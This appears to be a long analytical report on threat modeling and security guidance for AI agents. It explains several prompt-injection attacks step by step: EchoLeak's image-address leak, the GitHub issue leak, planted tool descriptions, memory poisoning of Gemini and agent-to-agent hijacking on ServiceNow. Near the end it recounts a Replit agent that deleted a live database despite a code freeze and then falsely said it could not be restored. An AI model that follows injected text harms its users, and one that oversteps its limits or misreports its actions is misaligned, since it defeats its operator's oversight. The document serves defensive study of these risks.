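*AAGATE* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls STRIDE "insufficient" for agents, but its lead author is also the lead author of MAESTRO and so has an interest in that verdict. The paper maps the components of a governance platform onto MAESTRO's seven layers and pairs the threats in each layer with a countermeasure. Zambare and colleagues applied MAESTRO to a prototype agent that monitors a computer network, and carried out two of the attacks. They replayed network traffic to overload the agent, and they altered the log file that served as its memory. Status updates slowed down and the computing load rose, so the threats were real. But STRIDE already covers both denial of service and tampering with a data store, so the experiment doesn't show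 that MAESTRO finds more threats than STRIDE.

### MATRA and the OpenClaw case

Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026), in *MATRA*, begin with the harm and work back to the attack. Their method has four stages:

1. The team draws the data-flow diagram and lists the assets, such as databases and credentials.
2. The system's owners rate how bad it would be if each asset lost its confidentiality, integrity or availability, and the team turns the answers into specific scenarios.
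3. For each scenario, the team builds an attack tree. The harm is at the root. Below it are the objectives that must all succeed, then techniques for each objective, and finally the concrete ways to use each technique in this system.
4. The team rates the likelihood of each concrete way as low, moderate or high and calculates the risk.

The calculation takes the highest likelihood under each objective, because an attacker will choose the easiest way. It then takes the lowest result across the objectives, because the attacker needs all of them. The team scores low as 1 and high as 3 and multiplies likelihood by impact, so risk runs from 1 to 9.

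The case study is about OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, used by a developer who runs an online booking platform alone. The agent takes instructions through the messaging app Telegram, answers customers' emails, runs shell commands and can query the live database. Van hamme and colleagues identified seven assets and nine harmful scenarios, and rated eight of the nine as high impact. They worked out three of the scenarios in detail.

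| Scenario | Who causes it | Risk by default | Risk with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of customer records | A malicious customer, by email | 9 | Still 9 with a sandbox; 3 after adding an email allow-list and output cleaning |
| Overload of the booking platform | A competitor, through a web page | 9 | 3 with limits on database queries |
| Corruption of booking records | Nobody; the agent makes a mistake | 6 | 3 with a read-only database account |

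In the theft scenario, a customer sends a support email with an attachment that contains hidden instructions. The agent reads the attachment, looks up other customers' records and sends them out. It can send them by shell command, by email, or by putting the data into the address of an image in its Telegram reply, because Telegram fetches the image without anyone clicking. A sandbox that cuts off the network blocks the shell command, but the email tool and the Telegram reply work outside the sandbox, so the risk stays at 9. It falls to 3 only when the developer also restricts who can receive the agent's emails and strips suspicious addresses from its replies.

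The likelihood of a successful injection stays high throughout, because reading customers' emails is the agent's job. The entire reduction comes from making the other objective, getting the data out, less likely to succeed. Van hamme and colleagues conclude that limiting what an injected instruction can do works better than relying on detection.

The corruption scenario has no attacker. The developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings older than 90 days, and the agent writes a database command that leaves out the word "unpaid". Paying customers lose their bookings, and the payment software starts issuing refunds. The paper suggests a read-only account, which would prevent this but would also stop the agent from cancelling the unpaid bookings. Its other suggestion, having a person confirm each change before the database makes it permanent, is more practical.

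Experts assigned these scores by judgment rather than by running trial attacks, so the drop from 9 to 3 is best read as a ranking of safeguards, not as a two-thirds reduction in danger.

### Eighteen theft paths

The coding agent is simple enough for the company to count its theft paths. Each path combines an untrusted source that carries the instruction, a secret to steal and an outlet through which the secret can leave. The three sources, two secrets and three outlets listed earlier give 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 paths.

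| Change | Sources × secrets × outlets | Paths left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 × 2 × 3 | 18 |
| The agent can no longer post comments | 3 × 2 × 2 | 12 |
| The agent can no longer reach the credential | 3 × 1 × 3 | 9 |
| Both of these | 3 × 1 × 2 | 6 |
| A filter screens everything the agent reads, but sometimes fails | 3 × 2 × 3 | 18, each less likely to work |

Removing one secret eliminates more paths than removing one outlet because there are fewer secrets. Uploading a package requires the credential, so an agent without it probably can't upload. If so, removing the credential also closes an outlet, leaving 3 × 1 × 2 = 6 paths instead of 9.

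The filter is worth having, but the company can't count a filtered path as closed, because an attacker can keep trying. If the filter catches 90% of planted instructions and the attempts are independent, someone who posts 22 differently worded issues has about a 90% chance of getting at least one past it (1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90). The model might still ignore that instruction, but one that succeeds can name both secrets and all three outlets, so the attacker doesn't need to succeed separately on each path. A filter that screens only the public issues is weaker still, because it doesn't cover the 12 paths that start from web pages and documentation.

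Splitting the agent's work into two sessions, as described earlier, preserves more of its usefulness. The session that reads public text has three untrusted sources, one secret (the source code) and two outlets (web requests and comments), which makes six theft paths. The publishing session has no untrusted source and therefore no theft paths, provided it doesn't read text written by the other session, which could include a planted instruction along with a proposed fix. Publishing doesn't require a language model, so the company can avoid that problem by having an ordinary program publish the fix after the human review. If the session that fixes bugs can also work without the private source code, no theft paths remain.

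The count treats all paths as equal, although losing the deployment credential would probably be much worse than losing some source code. It covers only theft, so it misses attacks such as getting the agent to upload a tampered package, which don't require a secret to leave the company. Finally, the count is too low if the list omits an outlet. If the agent also sends error reports to an outside service, for example, there are four outlets and 24 paths.

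### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Some rules are short enough for a team to apply in a meeting. They are compact threat models, because someone has already analyzed a whole class of systems and turned the result into a condition that a design must meet.

The best-known rule is from the software developer Simon Willison, whose *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can use an agent that has all three to steal the data. The path count is the product of these three factors, so the rule gives a clear target of eliminating one factor completely, which reduces the count to zero. An agent with one source, one secret and one outlet has only one theft path, but it still has all three factors.

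Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea. In the version that Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) reproduces, an agent may have at most two of three properties within a session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it changes state or communicates externally.

"Changes state" means altering something outside the conversation, such as a file or a booking, so this rule covers some sabotage as well as theft. Meta presents the rule as an interim measure, "until robustness research allows us to reliably detect and refuse prompt injection". According to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*, an agent that needs all three properties should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. Meta's example, an assistant that reads incoming mail, searches the inbox and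 sends replies, has all three.

The split design still violates the Rule of Two because the session that reads public issues can also see private source code and post comments. The company would have to remove one of these three abilities or have a person approve each comment.

However, the rules leave out many risks. Meta's diagram, as Conffab describes it, labels every pair of properties "Safe", which overstates their safety. For example, an agent passes both Willison's test and Meta's if it reads public issues and can edit a project's public installation guide but has no access to anything private. A stranger could still get it to add a harmful command to the guide, and users would run it.

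An agent can also do harm without any untrusted input. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a calendar agent that resolves scheduling conflicts. A user enters an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and tells the user's colleagues why. The agent had private data and a way to communicate but received no untrusted input, so the Rule of Two would have allowed it.

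Supervision also has a weakness, as Doshi and colleagues point out, because people who get too many confirmation requests stop reading them. The rules are useful for quickly rejecting a dangerous design, but a design that passes still needs analysis.

### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

The calendar agent's mistake is the kind of accident that safety engineers study. Engineers in aviation and other high-risk fields use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend it for AI agents. STPA's premise is that complex systems can cause losses even when every component works as designed, because the components interact in unintended ways. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) divides the method into four steps.

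The first step is to define the losses that the owners can't accept and the hazards that could lead to them. One loss for the company would be users installing harmful or broken software. The *STPA Handbook* (2018), by Leveson and Thomas, defines a hazard as a state of the whole system that leads to a loss in some worst-case environment. It must also be a state that the designers want to prevent. For the coding agent, "the registry offers a version that has not passed its tests" is a hazard. "The agent reads public text" isn't, because reading it is part of the agent's purpose, just as flying is part of an aircraft's. Reversing the registry hazard gives the constraint that the registry must offer only versions that have passed their tests.

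The handbook recommends keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards so that reviewers can see what is missing. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which applies STPA to frontier AI systems, identifies eight hazards.

In the second step, the team draws the control structure, which shows who controls what. The maintainers are at the top and give the agent its tasks, and the agent controls the code, the tests and the releases. Commands go down, and feedback such as test results goes back up. Each controller has a "process model", its beliefs about the thing it controls. The handbook warns that an arrow for a command does not imply that anyone obeys the command. This warning applies well to language models, because a standing instruction such as "never publish untested code" is a command that the agent may not follow.

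The third step is to look for unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard in some circumstances. There are four types, and each has a counterpart in the coding agent:

- the agent fails to give a necessary command, for instance by not releasing the fix for a serious flaw;
- it gives a command that causes harm, such as publishing a version that contains private files;
- it gives a command at the wrong time or in the wrong order, such as publishing before the tests have run on the final code;
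- it stops a command too soon or continues it for too long, for instance by breaking off an upload and leaving users with an incomplete package.

The fourth step is to explain how each unsafe action could happen. For example, an agent might publish code before the tests have run on the final version. The agent fixes a bug, runs the tests and notes that they passed. It then tidies up one more file and introduces an error. Relying on its earlier note, it publishes without rerunning the tests. This scenario involves no attacker. Every action is within the agent's permissions, and the tests, the registry and the network all work correctly. The failure occurs because the agent's process model was true when the agent formed it but is now out of date.

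Thomas (2024) teaches the method with a similar case, a spacecraft descending to land. Its legs vibrate as they unfold, the sensors register a touchdown, and the computer switches off the thrusters while the craft is still in the air. Once the team sees that the danger is a mistaken belief, the remedy for the coding agent is fairly clear. An ordinary program compares a digital fingerprint of the tested code with one of the code about to be published, and blocks the release if they differ.

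The security version, STPA-Sec, has the same steps, but in the fourth the team also considers deliberate causes. Suppose a stranger writes in an issue that the tests are broken and that the maintainers have agreed to skip them, and the agent believes it and publishes. The fingerprint check would stop this release too, even if nobody had thought of that trick. The main attraction of STPA for agents is that a safeguard that enforces a constraint works whether the cause is an attack or a mistake, so the team doesn't have to predict every attack. But the team has to choose the right constraint. The same check wouldn't stop a malicious change that the agent made before the tests and that the tests don't detect.

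Doshi and colleagues took the approach further with their calendar agent. They asked what each affected person values and inverted the answers to get the losses. They then turned the resulting requirements into exact rules. For instance, the agent may not email private details to anyone who isn't entitled to them, and it must email every attendee after each change to an event. A program outside the agent would check every tool call against these rules. It would block some actions, require or allow others, and ask the user only about doubtful ones.

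To test the rules, they built a formal model of the system in Alloy, a language for checking designs by exhaustive search. Without the rules, the search quickly found sequences in which private data leaked. With them, it found none within the limits of the search, and the agent could still reschedule events and notify people. This is a stronger result than a test in which no leak happens to occur, but it applies to a model of the agent, and they had not yet built the program that enforces the rules. The rules also depend on labels that mark which data is private, and the common standard for connecting tools to agents, the Model Context Protocol, doesn't require tools to supply them.

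### Objections and replies

A common complaint is that the result depends on who does the analysis. Van hamme and colleagues concede that their attack trees can be no more complete than the analyst's knowledge and the threat catalogs the analyst consults. Small choices also affect the result. In the OpenClaw study, the impact of corrupted booking records is rated high if an attacker causes it and moderate if it is an accident. The method applies the higher rating to the whole scenario, so the case without an attacker gets a risk of 6, when the rating for accidents would have given it a 4. Zambare and colleagues present MAESTRO's seven layers, but their table sorts threats into categories such as "memory" and "planning", which aren't among the seven, so a second team could hardly reproduce the sorting.

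Defenders reply that a structured method at least makes mistakes easier to find. Anyone can look up a rating in an attack tree and dispute it, and when a new technique appears, they can use the tree to find which scenarios it affects. Thomas has proposed a formal way to write STPA scenarios, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly to help reviewers look for gaps. This helps, but reviewers still need to know the threats, so the better methods use catalogs as an input, and lists and threat modeling don't really seem to be competing. MATRA, for example, has the analyst consult OWASP's and MITRE's lists while building the trees.

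The objection that threat modeling has no pass mark is harder to answer. A company can set its own pass conditions, such as "no session has all three properties of the Rule of Two" or "no release without matching fingerprints". An auditor can check these with a clear yes or no, arguably more easily than whether an agent's access matches its tasks. But the company chose the conditions, so if it overlooked an outlet, it would still pass the audit.

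Threat modeling also takes time. The email system that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues studied has only 10 processes, 27 data flows, 7 data stores and 2 external entities, but the usual STRIDE mapping still produces at least 166 combinations of element and threat to consider (60 + 81 + 21 + 4). They cite an older study that found STRIDE fairly slow and prone to missing threats. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes STPA as "labour-intensive" too.

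Software can do some of this work. *ASTRIDE* uses AI models to read an architecture diagram and list the threats. Seven developers of the email system rated the three methods tried on it and preferred ThreatFinderAI, the only one with its own software. However, they had only read a report on the results and hadn't used the methods themselves. They also asked for templates, short training sessions and a connection to their task-tracking system.

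Automating threat modeling brings new risks. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to AI-assisted safety tools and finds, among other hazards, that someone could steer the analysis by tampering with the system's description. A company that lets a language model read its design documents and write the threat model has built another agent that may follow instructions in the text it reads.

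The last difficulty is that diagrams go out of date. A conventional program calls the services its developers wrote into it, but an agent chooses its tools as it works and may use them in an order the diagram doesn't show. Part of the solution is for the diagram to show everything the agent could reach, not just what it usually uses. The 18 paths don't depend on the order of the agent's actions, so they remain correct as long as its permissions don't change.

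This reply fails if the agent can find and connect new tools by itself, because each new tool may add a source or an outlet. Huang and colleagues propose sending every outside action through a single gateway, keeping a register of agents and their capabilities, and continuously updating the threat map from both. Doshi and colleagues prefer agents with one narrow task, since it is hard to write precise safety requirements for an agent that can do anything. For the coding agent, the narrow option takes less work. The company can fix the list of tools, block everything else at the gateway, and recount the paths whenever someone asks to add a tool.

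## Missed failures: attacks through content, tools and memory

A company can refuse an unsafe tool only if somebody there knows what makes a tool unsafe, and most teams learn such things from published guidance. When researchers and criminals began breaking working agents in 2025, the people who built those agents could draw on at least five documents:

- NCSC and CISA's *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, the 2023 advice from the British and American cyber agencies and their partners;
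- version 1.1 of the risk list for language-model applications, from OWASP (2023);
- the generative AI profile of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), also known as AI 600-1;
- OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in the next edition of the language-model list;
- the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), which came out in March of that year.

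An attack that succeeds despite such guidance doesn't always show that the guidance was at fault. There are four possibilities:

- The attack is absent from the text.
- The text covers the attack only for chatbots, which answer questions, and leaves out systems that act.
- The text names the attack but offers no safeguard that a developer could build.
- The text covers the attack adequately, and somebody didn't follow it.

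More guidance can't help where people ignored adequate advice, so lumping these cases together makes the documents look worse than they were.

### Instructions hidden in content

Indirect prompt injection is the way in for most of the attacks described here. Researchers at the firm Aim Security found EchoLeak, the 2025 exploit against Microsoft's Copilot. It works in four steps:

1. The attacker emails an employee. The email contains instructions for Copilot, but their wording suggests that they are for the employee, which gets them past Microsoft's filter for injected instructions.
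2. Later, the employee asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot searches the employee's mail and files for relevant text and retrieves the attacker's email together with confidential documents.
3. Following the email, Copilot picks out the most sensitive text it has retrieved and adds it to the web address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's browser loads the image, and the request carries the data out. Microsoft allowed images only from approved sites, but the attacker could route the request through a Microsoft service on the approved list.

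The employee never has to open the email or click a link. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers and said it had affected no customers.

OWASP had described something very similar in 2023. In one of its scenarios, instructions on a web page cause a language model to insert an image whose address contains a summary of the conversation, and the user's browser sends the conversation out when it loads the image. OWASP also conceded that no safeguard inside the model is foolproof. It recommended limiting what the model can reach, asking the user before privileged operations such as sending email, marking outside text as untrusted, and treating the model as an untrusted user.

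Some of this advice would not have stopped EchoLeak. Copilot never sent an email, so a rule about approving emails would not have applied, and labeling untrusted text works only if the label changes how the model treats it. The more useful advice was in a separate entry on output handling, where OWASP tells developers to validate and encode the model's output before other software acts on it. A team had to read the two entries together to see that displaying a picture can amount to sending a message. Counting theft paths makes this easier to see, because the team has to list every way data can leave the system.

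NCSC and CISA mention prompt injection once, as an example of how attackers cause unintended behavior, and don't distinguish indirect injection from direct. They ask for "appropriate checks and sanitisation of data and inputs", but these have the same weakness as input validation in SP 800-53, because the attacker's email is valid text. Their one better idea is to manage AI-generated content according to the sensitivity of its inputs. Under a strict version of that rule, an answer that draws on confidential files could not include an image from an outside address. But they give the idea only part of a sentence, and a developer would have to invent the mechanism.

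NIST's 2024 profile accurately defines indirect prompt injection and reports that researchers had already used it to steal proprietary data and run malicious code. The suggested action that mentions prompt injection by name is red teaming, which could reveal that Copilot leaks data, but the developer would still have to work out what to change. The profile emphasizes testing because its working group concentrated on governance, content provenance, pre-deployment testing and incident disclosure, and most of the suggested actions deal with those subjects.

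NIST went further in its 2025 taxonomy, which covers leaks through images and forwarded emails. Because no current defense offers full protection, NIST suggests that designers assume prompt injection is possible whenever a model reads untrusted text. They could then use several models with different permissions, or let a model reach untrusted sources only through well-defined interfaces.

The attack was known, and Microsoft had followed some of the advice. Its filter failed, and then its restriction on images did too. Nothing prevented a single answer from drawing on both a stranger's email and confidential files. A developer who relied only on the 2023 government guidelines would have been worse off, because they included the attack's name but no usable safeguard.

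### Misuse of delegated authority

In EchoLeak, the attacker only needed Copilot to read and to write an answer. Many agents can do much more, and when one becomes a confused deputy, the harm depends on what it is authorized to do.

In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated this with the official tool that connects agents to GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. The agent has access to a developer's public project and several private ones. A stranger posts an issue in the public project. When the developer asks the agent to look through the open issues, it acts on the stranger's text by opening the private projects and putting what it finds into a proposed change to the public project, where anyone can read it. The attack doesn't rely on a programming error in the tool that could be patched. In the demonstration, the leaked details included the owner's salary.

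This attack is nearly the same as the poisoned bug report in the coding agent example. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario) cites it as a case of a vulnerable supply chain, in which attackers poison the components that an agent loads while running. That label fits badly, because the GitHub tool was genuine and worked as designed. The label matters to a team going through a list item by item, because checks on suppliers and signatures would have found nothing wrong with the tool.

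Guidance on the underlying weakness was good by then. OWASP's 2023 list used the term "confused deputy", and its entry on plugins (add-on tools for language models) describes an attacker using indirect prompt injection to take over a user's code repositories and lock the user out. The entry also identifies the design error, which is that the plugin treats everything the model writes as though the user had written it. An earlier draft (OWASP, 2023) had a separate entry, "Permission Issues", for missing authorization checks between plugins. In version 1.1 the point appears inside the plugin entry, where someone who reads only the ten headings won't see it.

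The 2025 entry on excessive agency is more practical. OWASP traces the problem to too much functionality, too many permissions or too much autonomy, and gives the example of an assistant that summarizes a user's incoming mail. An attacker sends an email that gets the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. The developer could prevent this by choosing a mail tool that can't send or by giving the assistant read-only access to the account. The developer could also have the user press "send" on every message, but that depends on the user noticing the attack.

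OWASP also advises running an agent's actions "in the context of that specific user", with the minimum privileges necessary. Only the second half of this advice would have protected the GitHub user. The agent in the demonstration already ran in its user's context, and the user was entitled to see the private projects, so checking the user's identity would not have stopped the attack. Reading issues in a public project requires no access to private ones, so the agent could have used a key limited to that project, which would have defeated the attack.

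The 2023 government guidelines from NCSC and CISA also apply directly to this case. The agencies say that if an AI component triggers actions, such as amending files or sending output to external systems, the developer should apply "appropriate restrictions to the possible actions", with fail-safes outside the AI if necessary. They also call for least privilege. The developer has to decide which restrictions are appropriate, but an experienced engineer could have built a safe design from this advice. The guidelines therefore covered the case adequately, but people did not follow them, partly because one broad key is more convenient than a separate key for each project.

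### Malicious and altered tools

An attacker can exploit an agent's tools in several ways. A tool's code can be malicious from the start or become malicious through an update. An attacker can also put instructions in a tool's description. The model reads the description on every pass through the agent loop, so it may follow those instructions even if it never uses the tool. For instance, the description of a date converter for the coding agent could include a note that any tool that posts comments needs the contents of the configuration file "for authentication". The model would read this note before opening any bug reports.

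Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in which separate programs called servers offer tools to any agent that connects. Chu points out that an agent can't tell a malicious server from a legitimate one, and that hidden instructions in tool descriptions can make the agent leak data. Chu calls this a "production incident" but doesn't identify a victim or a loss, so it is safer to treat it as a demonstrated technique. Research on MCP security is growing quickly, and by April 2026 the survey included seven peer-reviewed papers on it.

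A well-documented case of an altered tool is Amazon Q, a coding assistant that developers install as an editor extension. In July 2025 an outsider got a change into the extension's public source code, because an access key in Amazon's build system had broader rights than it needed. Amazon then published the altered version as an official update to the extension, which had been installed close to a million times. It contained a prompt telling an AI agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon said that a syntax error had kept the planted code from running and that no customers lost anything, which was in good part luck.

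The supplier advice in force at the time would have steered customers toward this product. In its 2023 list, OWASP told developers to use only reputable plugins, test them, keep a signed inventory of components and use signatures for external code. Amazon is a reputable supplier, and a signature wouldn't have exposed the change because the outsider altered the code before Amazon released it. In its 2024 profile, NIST asks organizations to include third-party plugins in their impact documentation and to keep lists of approved providers. A company could have done both and still installed the update.

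The effective safeguard was on Amazon's side, where a build key with narrower rights would have kept the outsider out. NCSC and CISA ask for access controls on the pipelines that process models and data, and SP 800-53 has covered excessive access rights for far longer. On the customer's side, an assistant without permission to delete cloud resources could not have carried out that part of the prompt. Both safeguards are ordinary least privilege, which written guidance already covers, so the gap here is in applying it.

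The same is largely true of malicious add-ons for OpenClaw, the open-source personal agent in the MATRA case study. In early 2026 the firm Koi Security examined 2,857 add-ons in OpenClaw's public registry and found that 341, about one in eight, were malicious. Most came with instructions to install a supposed prerequisite, which was password-stealing software. Criminals have disguised malware as a necessary download for decades, and the advice to use only reputable and tested plugins fits this case well. That advice is harder to follow when anyone can publish to the registry and users expect to add a new ability in seconds.

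Neither OWASP's plugin entry nor the 2023 government guidelines mention attacks through tool descriptions, where the instructions travel from the tool to the model. The OWASP entry deals almost entirely with what the model sends to the plugin. For example, it recommends separate typed fields and warns against passing along raw database commands. NIST's 2025 taxonomy lists third-party plugins among the dependencies of an AI system but does not discuss them further. The older documents predate MCP, which appeared in November 2024, but they could have discussed the weakness because the plugins that OpenAI introduced for ChatGPT in 2023 already came with descriptions for the model to read.

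### False entries in long-term memory

An agent that keeps notes between sessions can carry an attack from one session to another. The attacker gets the agent to save a false note. Days or weeks later, the scaffolding loads the note into an unrelated session, where it looks like something the agent learned from its own experience. Saving and reading notes are both routine, so, as Chu observes, nothing may look wrong at either moment.

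A shared memory can also undo the protection the company gets from splitting the coding agent's work into two sessions, as described earlier. A stranger can write an issue that leads the session that reads public text to save a note that "the maintainers want the deployment settings included in each package, for debugging". The publishing session, which has the credential, then reads the note. That session had no theft paths before, but now it has at least one, with the memory as the untrusted source, the credential as the secret and the package upload as the outlet.

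The attacker also has to post only one issue to get many attempts. If the model acts on the planted note in only 2% of sessions, the chance that it does so at least once in 50 sessions is about 64% (1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64), assuming the sessions are independent.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated memory planting on Google's Gemini in February 2025. A user asked Gemini to summarize a document that contained hidden instructions. Gemini tended not to use its tools while handling an untrusted document, so the instructions told it to wait and save false information when the user next typed a word such as "yes". Gemini treated the user's reply as permission and saved to its long-term memory that the user was 102 years old and believed the earth is flat. Google rated both the likelihood and the impact as low. That was reasonable for a chatbot with trivial false memories, but the same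 attack would be more serious in an agent that publishes software.

Chu describes a stronger technique, MINJA, in which the attacker has no direct access to the memory or any document and only types queries to the agent, as an ordinary user would. Its developers succeeded in injecting entries into the memory 98.2% of the time, though this figure doesn't measure how often the attacks led to harm. Other work in the survey found that injected entries can redirect an agent's actions across tasks.

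The guidance said little about attacks on agent memory. NCSC and CISA discuss poisoning of training data and user feedback but not agent memory. OWASP's 2023 entry on poisoning covers pre-training, fine-tuning and embeddings (numerical representations of text that software uses to search documents). NIST's 2025 taxonomy comes closest with "knowledge base poisoning", in which an attacker adds a document to the collection that a chatbot searches for its answers. One technique it cites needs only a single poisoned document. But the taxonomy discusses this attack only for chatbots, and its short section on agents lists memory as a feature that some agents have without discussing attacks on it.

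Document collections and agent memory need different protections. A company can protect a document collection by restricting who may add to it. That restriction doesn't protect agent memory, because the agent writes the false entry itself and has permission to do so. The company would need other rules, such as recording where each note came from and stopping any session that has read public text from saving notes that other sessions will load.

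One practice from the 2023 guidelines also applies to agent memory. NCSC and CISA tell developers to keep versions of their assets so that they can "restore to a known good state" after a compromise. They don't list agent memory as an asset, but a company that keeps versions of it can delete everything the agent has noted since the attack. The company still has to discover the attack first, and testing is little help so far. Chu found no benchmark (a standard test set) for attacks that unfold across sessions, so developers have no common way to measure whether a memory defense works.

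### Compromise passed from one agent to another

Agents that work together usually exchange requests and results as text, so a hijacked agent can hijack the next one by writing to it. The second agent has even less reason to distrust its input than the first had, because the message comes from an agent it works with. An attacker can therefore use an agent with many public inputs but few permissions to reach one that has many permissions and takes no public input.

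AppOmni, a security firm, showed in November 2025 how this could happen on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to handle internal requests such as IT tickets. By default, agents on the platform could find one another and pass on tasks. In the attack, a user with few rights writes instructions into a ticket. When an administrator has a harmless agent process the ticket, the agent follows the instructions and passes a task to a more powerful agent. Because the administrator started the process, the second agent acts with the administrator's rights and can copy or alter records that the ticket's author has no right to see. The attack worked even with ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection switched on. ServiceNow replied that the agents were behaving as intended, and clarified its documentation.

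That was a researcher's demonstration, and public evidence of real attacks between agents is thin. Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that false messages between agents "misdirected entire clusters", and they present all ten of their risks as ones early adopters have experienced. Although they name incidents for several of the others, they name none for this one. Academic work is thin too. In a survey, Chu sorts papers by the part of the system attacked and how slowly the attack unfolds. Chu considers the most severe threats to be slow attacks on groups of agents, on the wider ecosystem of tools or on governance, but only 9 of 144 classifications (6.3%) concern them. One person did all the classifying, so the exact count could easily shift a little.

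The 2023 government guidelines don't mention one agent compromising another. OWASP's list from the same year covers part of the problem. It warns of plugins that "blindly trust other plugins". In one of its scenarios, a general-purpose model passes an unchecked response to a plugin whose administrative functions are meant for a more privileged model, and the plugin shuts down. NIST's 2025 taxonomy includes self-spreading injections, such as an email that makes a mail assistant send copies to everyone in the user's contact list. OWASP's 2025 entry on excessive agency finally names a "malicious/compromised peer agent" as a source of injected instructions.

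The safeguards in that entry do not fully match the threat. OWASP recommends that the systems an agent uses check every request against security policies instead of trusting the model's judgment. This is good general advice, but on ServiceNow the request arrived with an administrator's rights, so a check of those rights would have let it through. To refuse it, the system would have needed a record showing that the request came from a ticket somebody else wrote, two agents earlier. OWASP doesn't explain how to pass that information along, and Anthropic's question to NIST about inherited permissions concerns the same problem. AppOmni's more concrete recommendations included putting agents with different duties in separate teams and requiring supervision for the powerful ones.

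### Old weaknesses in new places

People who work on agent security tend to stress how new its problems are. Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that "the nature of security changed forever" once AI began to act. Chu argues that the threats to agents are more than scaled-up versions of the threats to language models, because agents keep memories, use tools and work with other agents.

Much of the evidence suggests more continuity than this. The confused deputy got its name in 1988, when the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler (a program that translates code) with permission to write to the directory that held the computer's billing records. A user who had no right to touch the billing file named it as the place for the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrote it. NIST says the flaw underlying prompt injection is similar to the one behind SQL injection, which is decades old. OWASP's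 2023 list already included a real attack in which someone planted a compromised package in a public registry to catch AI developers. In a slide presentation on agents, Sotiropoulos lists prompt injection, supply chain risks, poisoned retrieval and excessive agency under generative AI, the stage before agents.

Asking what ordinary least privilege would have done in each case also tests the claim of novelty. It would have stopped the GitHub leak and, if applied by Amazon, the tampering with Amazon Q. It would have limited the damage on ServiceNow if it had kept the powerful agent from altering records or taking tasks from any other agent. It would have done less against EchoLeak, because Copilot is meant to search mail and files. It would have protected Gemini's memory only if Google had treated saving a note as a privilege and withdrawn it as long as an untrusted document remained in the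 conversation.

The first three cases support the defenders of existing catalogs, while the other two and the instructions hidden in tool descriptions support their critics. In those last three, someone first has to recognize that an attacker can exploit an ordinary activity (showing an image, taking a note, reading a manual). Least privilege means limiting dangerous permissions, but it doesn't identify which permissions have become dangerous.

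Chu's findings support both sides. Every attack through tools in the survey has the same cause, which Chu calls "principal trust inversion", in which the agent gives text from a tool or a stranger the authority that belongs to its user. A shared cause makes the attacks look less like a series of surprises, and a catalog could address it in one place. But Chu also offers a proof that a safeguard in one layer of an agent can't detect an attack confined to another layer, which suggests that extending one or two controls won't be enough. The proof is only about detection, though, and a safeguard can limit an attack without detecting it. For example, a coding agent that has no deployment credential can't leak it, whether the instruction came from a bug report, a tool description, a false memory or another agent.

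The table separates tool descriptions from other tool attacks because the guidance treated them so differently.

| Class of attack | Incident or demonstration | What the guidance said | Type of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in content | EchoLeak, 2025: an email could make Copilot leak company files | OWASP described a leak through an image address; NCSC and CISA only named prompt injection | Covered by OWASP but only partly followed; no usable safeguard in the 2023 government guidelines |
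| Misuse of delegated authority | GitHub tool, 2025: a public issue led an agent to publish private data | OWASP called for minimum permissions; NCSC and CISA called for restricted actions | Adequately covered but not followed |
| Malicious or altered tools | Amazon Q, 2025: an official update contained a prompt to delete files, which failed to run | OWASP covered supplier checks and signing; NCSC and CISA covered access to pipelines | Adequately covered but not followed |
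| Instructions in tool descriptions | Malicious MCP servers: hidden text could make an agent leak data | OWASP dealt with what the model sends to a plugin, not with what the model reads about it | Absent |
| False entries in memory | Gemini, 2025: a document planted lasting false facts about the user | NIST covered poisoned document collections | Named only for chatbots |
| Compromise passed between agents | ServiceNow, 2025: a ticket could turn one agent against records that another could reach | OWASP named compromised peer agents; NIST described self-spreading injections | Named without a usable safeguard |

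## Missed failures: harmful actions that nobody asked for

An agent can also do serious damage without an attacker. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the program, and had repeatedly told the agent not to change anything without his permission. The agent still deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized, and the company began separating its customers' development databases from their live ones.

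This was an uninstructed action, a significant breach of an agent's limits that neither its operator nor an attacker directed. Engineers have used the remedy, keeping test systems apart from live ones, for decades. SP 800-53 covers it in enhancement CM-4(1), though only the high baseline includes that enhancement. Lemkin's freeze was just a sentence in the text that the model read, and the agent's database permissions did not enforce it. So the existing guidance was adequate for this case, provided somebody thought to apply it to an agent.

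### Why guidance built around attackers overlooks these failures

Security analysts usually start by asking what an attacker wants and how they could get in. They then put safeguards between outsiders and whatever is worth protecting, with the agent on the protected side along with the staff. This approach can miss harmful actions that the agent takes without an attacker's involvement, as can counting theft paths and Meta's Rule of Two.

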